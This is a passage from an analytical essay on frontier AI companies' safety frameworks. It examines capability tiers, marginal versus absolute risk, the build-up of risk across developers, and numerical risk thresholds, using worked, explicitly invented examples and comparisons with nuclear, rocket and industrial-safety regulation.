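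Companies' written policies do call for stricter safeguards as models become more capable. Google DeepMind, for example, recommends protection against better-funded attackers at its higher thresholds. Stelling and colleagues gave the company the highest mark, 50 per cent, for showing that safeguards match the danger, because it explained why each threshold needed a particular level of security. No company demonstrated that its safeguards would keep residual risk below a stated tolerance.

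The gaps are largest in the most hazardous tiers. G42 described its safeguards against misuse in detail for three levels but not for the fourth and highest. OpenAI's 2025 framework also did not detail the safeguards for its Critical level. Waiting until researchers know what works on such models may be sensible, but until then nobody can say what fraction of misuse attempts the safeguards would miss.

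Most thresholds depend only on what a model can do, so a model with a thousand users has to meet the same requirements as one with a billion. But Anthropic calls its list "capability or usage" thresholds, and its threshold for sabotage depends on how heavily people rely on the AI system and how much access it has to sensitive assets. *Silent Revision* also records that a threshold for AI research once covered models that people could use, or had used, to accelerate AI development substantially, and now covers only those they have used to do so. This makes the threshold depend on use, so the safeguards may arrive after the acceleration has begun. OpenAI's internal safety group can consider other companies' releases, but neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's automatically tightens the requirements as the number of models grows.

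Finally, no one can correct the total risk. Each company can tighten or loosen its own rules, and the EU's AI Office can order changes only from developers covered by European law. Some developers had published no framework when Stelling and colleagues chose their sample. Six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had promised one at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 but not delivered it, while Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither promised nor published one. Their models add to the total without using up anyone's share, as farm runoff does in a river. Anthropic would prefer outside bodies to judge developers' safety arguments and wants countries to harmonise their standards.

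The tiers therefore grade individual models by danger, but they do not divide a total.

### How much of the work do tiers do anyway?

A defender of the tiers could accept this and reply that the tiers achieve most of what dividing up a total risk would. They concentrate safeguards on the most dangerous models, as a regulator with a limit on total risk would also do. A company that uses classifiers to guard a model capable of helping with weapons, but lets anyone use a weak chatbot, is rationing risk by severity even if it has never calculated either model's risk.

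The number of sources may also matter less than in other industries. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts only three to ten frontier developers. If each kept its risk below some limit r, the total could not exceed 10r. Our uncertainty about r is probably much larger than a factor of ten, so dividing by the number of developers would be a minor refinement. This is a good argument for focusing first on each developer's limit. But it works only if such a limit exists and covers everything the developer does, including growth in the use of its models. It also leaves out less advanced models that are still dangerous, and altered copies of models whose weights anyone can download.

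Anthropic's recommendations for the industry come closer to limiting the total risk. If every developer could show that its models do not make anyone significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, the risk from misuse would stay close to what it would be without AI. In effect, each developer's share would be close to zero. But the word "significantly" leaves room for small increases to add up. If ten developers each increased the risk by 5 per cent of its original level, and each called that insignificant, the total could rise by half.

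One of Anthropic's commitments pushes standards upwards. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, although it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. If every company did the same, f would tend to fall across the industry. But companies also compare themselves with competitors to justify weaker safeguards.

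### Judging each model against its rivals

*Marginal risk* is the risk that a model adds to a baseline, such as human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model or its competitors' models. Absolute risk is the total. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* notes that marginal risk is generally easier to measure.

A developer can reasonably consider competitors' models when setting its own safeguards. If anyone can already download an equally capable model with no safeguards, strict safeguards on a second model may inconvenience ordinary users without preventing any attacks. Stelling and colleagues quote a clause based on this reasoning from version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. It says that if another developer released a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because "the incremental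 increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

Total risk is hard to apportion because marginal risks need not add up to it. Suppose two companies release equally capable models without safeguards, and an attacker needs only one of them. Withdrawing only one model would not reduce the risk, so each company's marginal risk is zero, even though the two models together create the whole risk. A regulator who limited each company's marginal risk would find both in compliance.

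The LessWrong post argues that one developer's marginal risk should be between a tenth and a third of the total, because there are few developers. A commenter objected with a case in which three developers each have an independent 80 per cent chance. If that is the chance of causing a catastrophe, the probability that at least one developer causes one is 99.2 per cent with all three and 96 per cent with any two. Each developer therefore adds 3.2 percentage points, a thirty-first of the total. If each chance were 1 per cent instead, each developer would add almost exactly a third of the total. The post's rule of thumb is sound for small, independent risks, but fails when the risks are large or when one model can substitute for another.

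Marginal comparisons also let the total risk rise over time. Suppose a rule allows any model that adds no more than 10 per cent to the risk present at its release. After 24 releases at the limit, the risk is 1.1²⁴ times its original level, or nearly ten times. If the rule instead measured each addition against the original level, the same 24 releases would raise the risk to 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4 times that level. A fixed baseline slows the growth but doesn't cap the total.

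*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) distinguishes a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Both baselines are fixed, but both companies may consider competitors' current models when deciding which safeguards are enough, so the baseline can still change at the stage where it affects the risk.

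GovAI warns that a company can weaken its safeguards without changing the total risk only under certain conditions. Accidents, such as a model giving harmful health advice, probably increase with the number of users, whatever other companies do. Even where the conditions hold, one careless developer could lead many others to relax their safeguards at once, or standards could erode in steps too small for anyone to notice. Koessler and colleagues add that if companies also counted the models they expect from competitors, each might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

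Other industries have less difficulty with marginal comparisons. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) mentions a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be no riskier than the existing state of the art. This works well when a new train replaces an old one, because the old train's risk disappears. But older AI models often stay in use after a new one is released, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are already on thousands of computers. Ziosi and colleagues list the build-up of risk across the industry as an unsolved problem, because companies measure risk in different ways and some of their baselines change.

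The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would build the moving baseline into the rules for models with downloadable weights. It recommends standardised evaluations for releases that match the best closed models, and lighter checks with more self-governance for those well below them. This saves effort on models that add little. But a model with a given ability to help with weapons could face the full evaluation this year and the lighter one next year, just because the best closed models had improved. Those closed models may also have safeguards that users could remove from a downloaded model. The framework acknowledges that further training can weaken open models' protections, and that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with a baseline.

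Anthropic's current policy offers some protection against the total risk rising unnoticed. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its own contribution is small. If it uses marginal risk to justify going ahead while industry-wide risk is high, it must also compare its safeguards with competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. These duties would help others see that the total was too high, but would not require Anthropic or anyone else to reduce it.

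### Putting a number on the risk

The tiers lack a numerical limit on risk, and Koessler and colleagues, of GovAI, propose adding one. This *risk threshold* could, for example, limit how far a model may increase the probability that criminals cause a certain amount of damage. A company could compare its risk estimate with this limit before each release, but for now Koessler and colleagues would rather use risk thresholds mainly to set the capability thresholds. American nuclear regulators similarly use safety goals to judge whether existing plants need new general requirements.

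The procedure starts with the acceptable risk. Analysts then model how an ability could lead to harm, find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and choose safeguards that would bring it back within the limit. To use invented numbers, suppose the limit is 0.0001 catastrophes per model per year, and analysts expect 1,000 attempts a year and safeguards that miss 10 per cent of them. The highest acceptable hazard is 0.0001 / (1,000 × 0.1), or one in a million per attempt, so the capability threshold belongs where a model reaches that hazard. If the next tier extends to a hazard of one in 100,000, its safeguards may miss only 1 per cent of attempts.

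This would meet two of the conditions that current frameworks fail, because the risks remaining at each tier would be comparable and the safeguards would tighten by a calculated amount. Koessler and colleagues add that a company that has fixed its limit in advance will find it harder to persuade itself later that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. They also note that the limit leaves companies free to develop better safeguards.

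Somebody still has to choose the limit, and precedents from other industries don't settle it. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ per year, a 100,000-fold difference. They think that regulators have the most legitimacy to decide, and that companies already make this choice implicitly whenever they release a model.

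The limit also has to specify what it covers. American rules for rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic releases and blast. The regulator later replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three, close to their sum of 90. A launch company could then accept more risk from debris if it had less from toxic gas. An AI company could trade off biological and cyber risks in the same way under a single limit. But both versions of the launch rules applied to each launch separately, so neither restricted the number of launches. Similarly, a risk threshold for each AI model wouldn't restrict the number of models. It becomes a risk share only if someone also sets a total, counts the models and reserves part of the total for new ones.

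Industrial safety offers a way to turn a risk threshold into required safeguards. The criteria that Stelling and colleagues used, from a 2025 proposal by Campos and colleagues, pair each measured level of danger with a measured level of control. A risk model should then show that the pair keeps the residual risk below the tolerance. Analysts derive a safety integrity level (SIL) under IEC 61508 in a similar way. If an AI model without safeguards would cause one catastrophe in 100 years, and the regulator tolerates one in 20,000 years, the safeguards may miss at most one attempt in 200. That corresponds to SIL 2 in the bands for equipment that acts on demand.

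The comparison fails when attackers can try again. If a filter misses one prompt in 200, someone who sends 1,000 independent variations has a 99.3 per cent chance of getting at least one through. An AI version of SIL would therefore have to measure the fraction of attackers, rather than prompts, that succeed before the company detects and blocks them. That fraction depends on the attackers' skill and persistence, and it changes when somebody publishes a new jailbreak. As with ordinary software, following a list of techniques for "AI SIL 2" would not show that the safeguards achieve the required rate.

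### If the inputs are expert guesses

Ziosi and colleagues point to 2025 proposals by Caputo, Murray, Wisakanto and their respective colleagues to make AI thresholds more rigorous with quantitative risk tiers and models of particular harm scenarios. Wisakanto and colleagues adapted their methods from nuclear power and aviation. Companies have been slower to adopt numbers. Stelling and colleagues report that NVIDIA scores hazards by likelihood, severity and how easily people can observe them, but does not seem to connect these scores to particular scenarios. No company in their study published probability or severity scores for its risk models.

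A scenario model resembles a fault tree. Koessler and colleagues describe a biological attack as five steps: forming the idea, acquiring the pathogen, producing more of it, preparing it for use and releasing it. As an invented example, suppose experts put a group's chances of completing these steps at 25, 20, 20, 25 and 20 per cent, each assuming success in the earlier ones. Multiplying them gives an overall chance of 0.05 per cent. If an AI model doubles the chances of producing more of the pathogen and of preparing it for use, the overall chance rises to 0.2 per cent. With one serious attempt a year, successful attacks would go from one every 2,000 years to one every 500, on average.

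One objection is that the experts are guessing, with few past incidents to check their estimates against. Errors also multiply along with the probabilities. If each of the five original estimates were three times too low, the result would be 243 times too low (3⁵). If the errors were independent, some would cancel, and the typical error would be a factor of about 12 (3 raised to the square root of 5). Even then, the risk with the AI model could be anywhere from about one attack in 40 years to one in 6,000 years. Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may span too broad a range to indicate a clear line. A company that wants to release its model also has a reason to prefer the low end of that range.

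Koessler and colleagues accept most of this, and call unreliable estimates the main limitation of risk thresholds. They would let the estimates inform decisions but not determine them, alongside capability tests, expert judgement and principles such as several independent layers of protection. A company could ask a different assessor about each step, which would make it harder for any of them to manipulate the final figure and should make their errors more independent. Regulators could check the estimates or produce their own. Raman and colleagues recommend thresholds that are "good, not perfect", with wide safety margins.

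Another reply is that setting safeguards without a numerical estimate still involves guessing. Whoever decides that safeguards must tighten only once a model helps novices has already judged how many novices would try and how often they would succeed. That judgement is much easier to dispute when it is written down as 20 per cent than when it is expressed as "meaningful uplift", because nobody has said what would make the phrase wrong.

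These replies are more convincing for comparisons than for totals. In the invented example, the AI model makes an attack four times as likely whatever the true chances of acquiring or releasing the pathogen. Those steps are the same with and without the model, so errors in estimating them cancel. Gryphon's relative estimates for altered influenza viruses had the same advantage. A company can use such ratios to decide which safeguard to improve first or how much stricter the next tier should be. Adding up the risk from every developer requires absolute figures, in which the errors don't cancel, and every developer would have to use the same method. Even in the nuclear industry, which has decades of practice, Japanese and American estimates for similar reactors differ roughly tenfold, and differences in data and assumptions may explain part of that gap.

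The necessary information is also split between companies and governments. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence on how many malicious groups exist, what they can do and what they want. A company can therefore test how many attempts its safeguards miss, but it has to guess how many serious attempts to expect. Governments have better evidence about the attackers and depend on companies for information about the models, their use and their safeguards.
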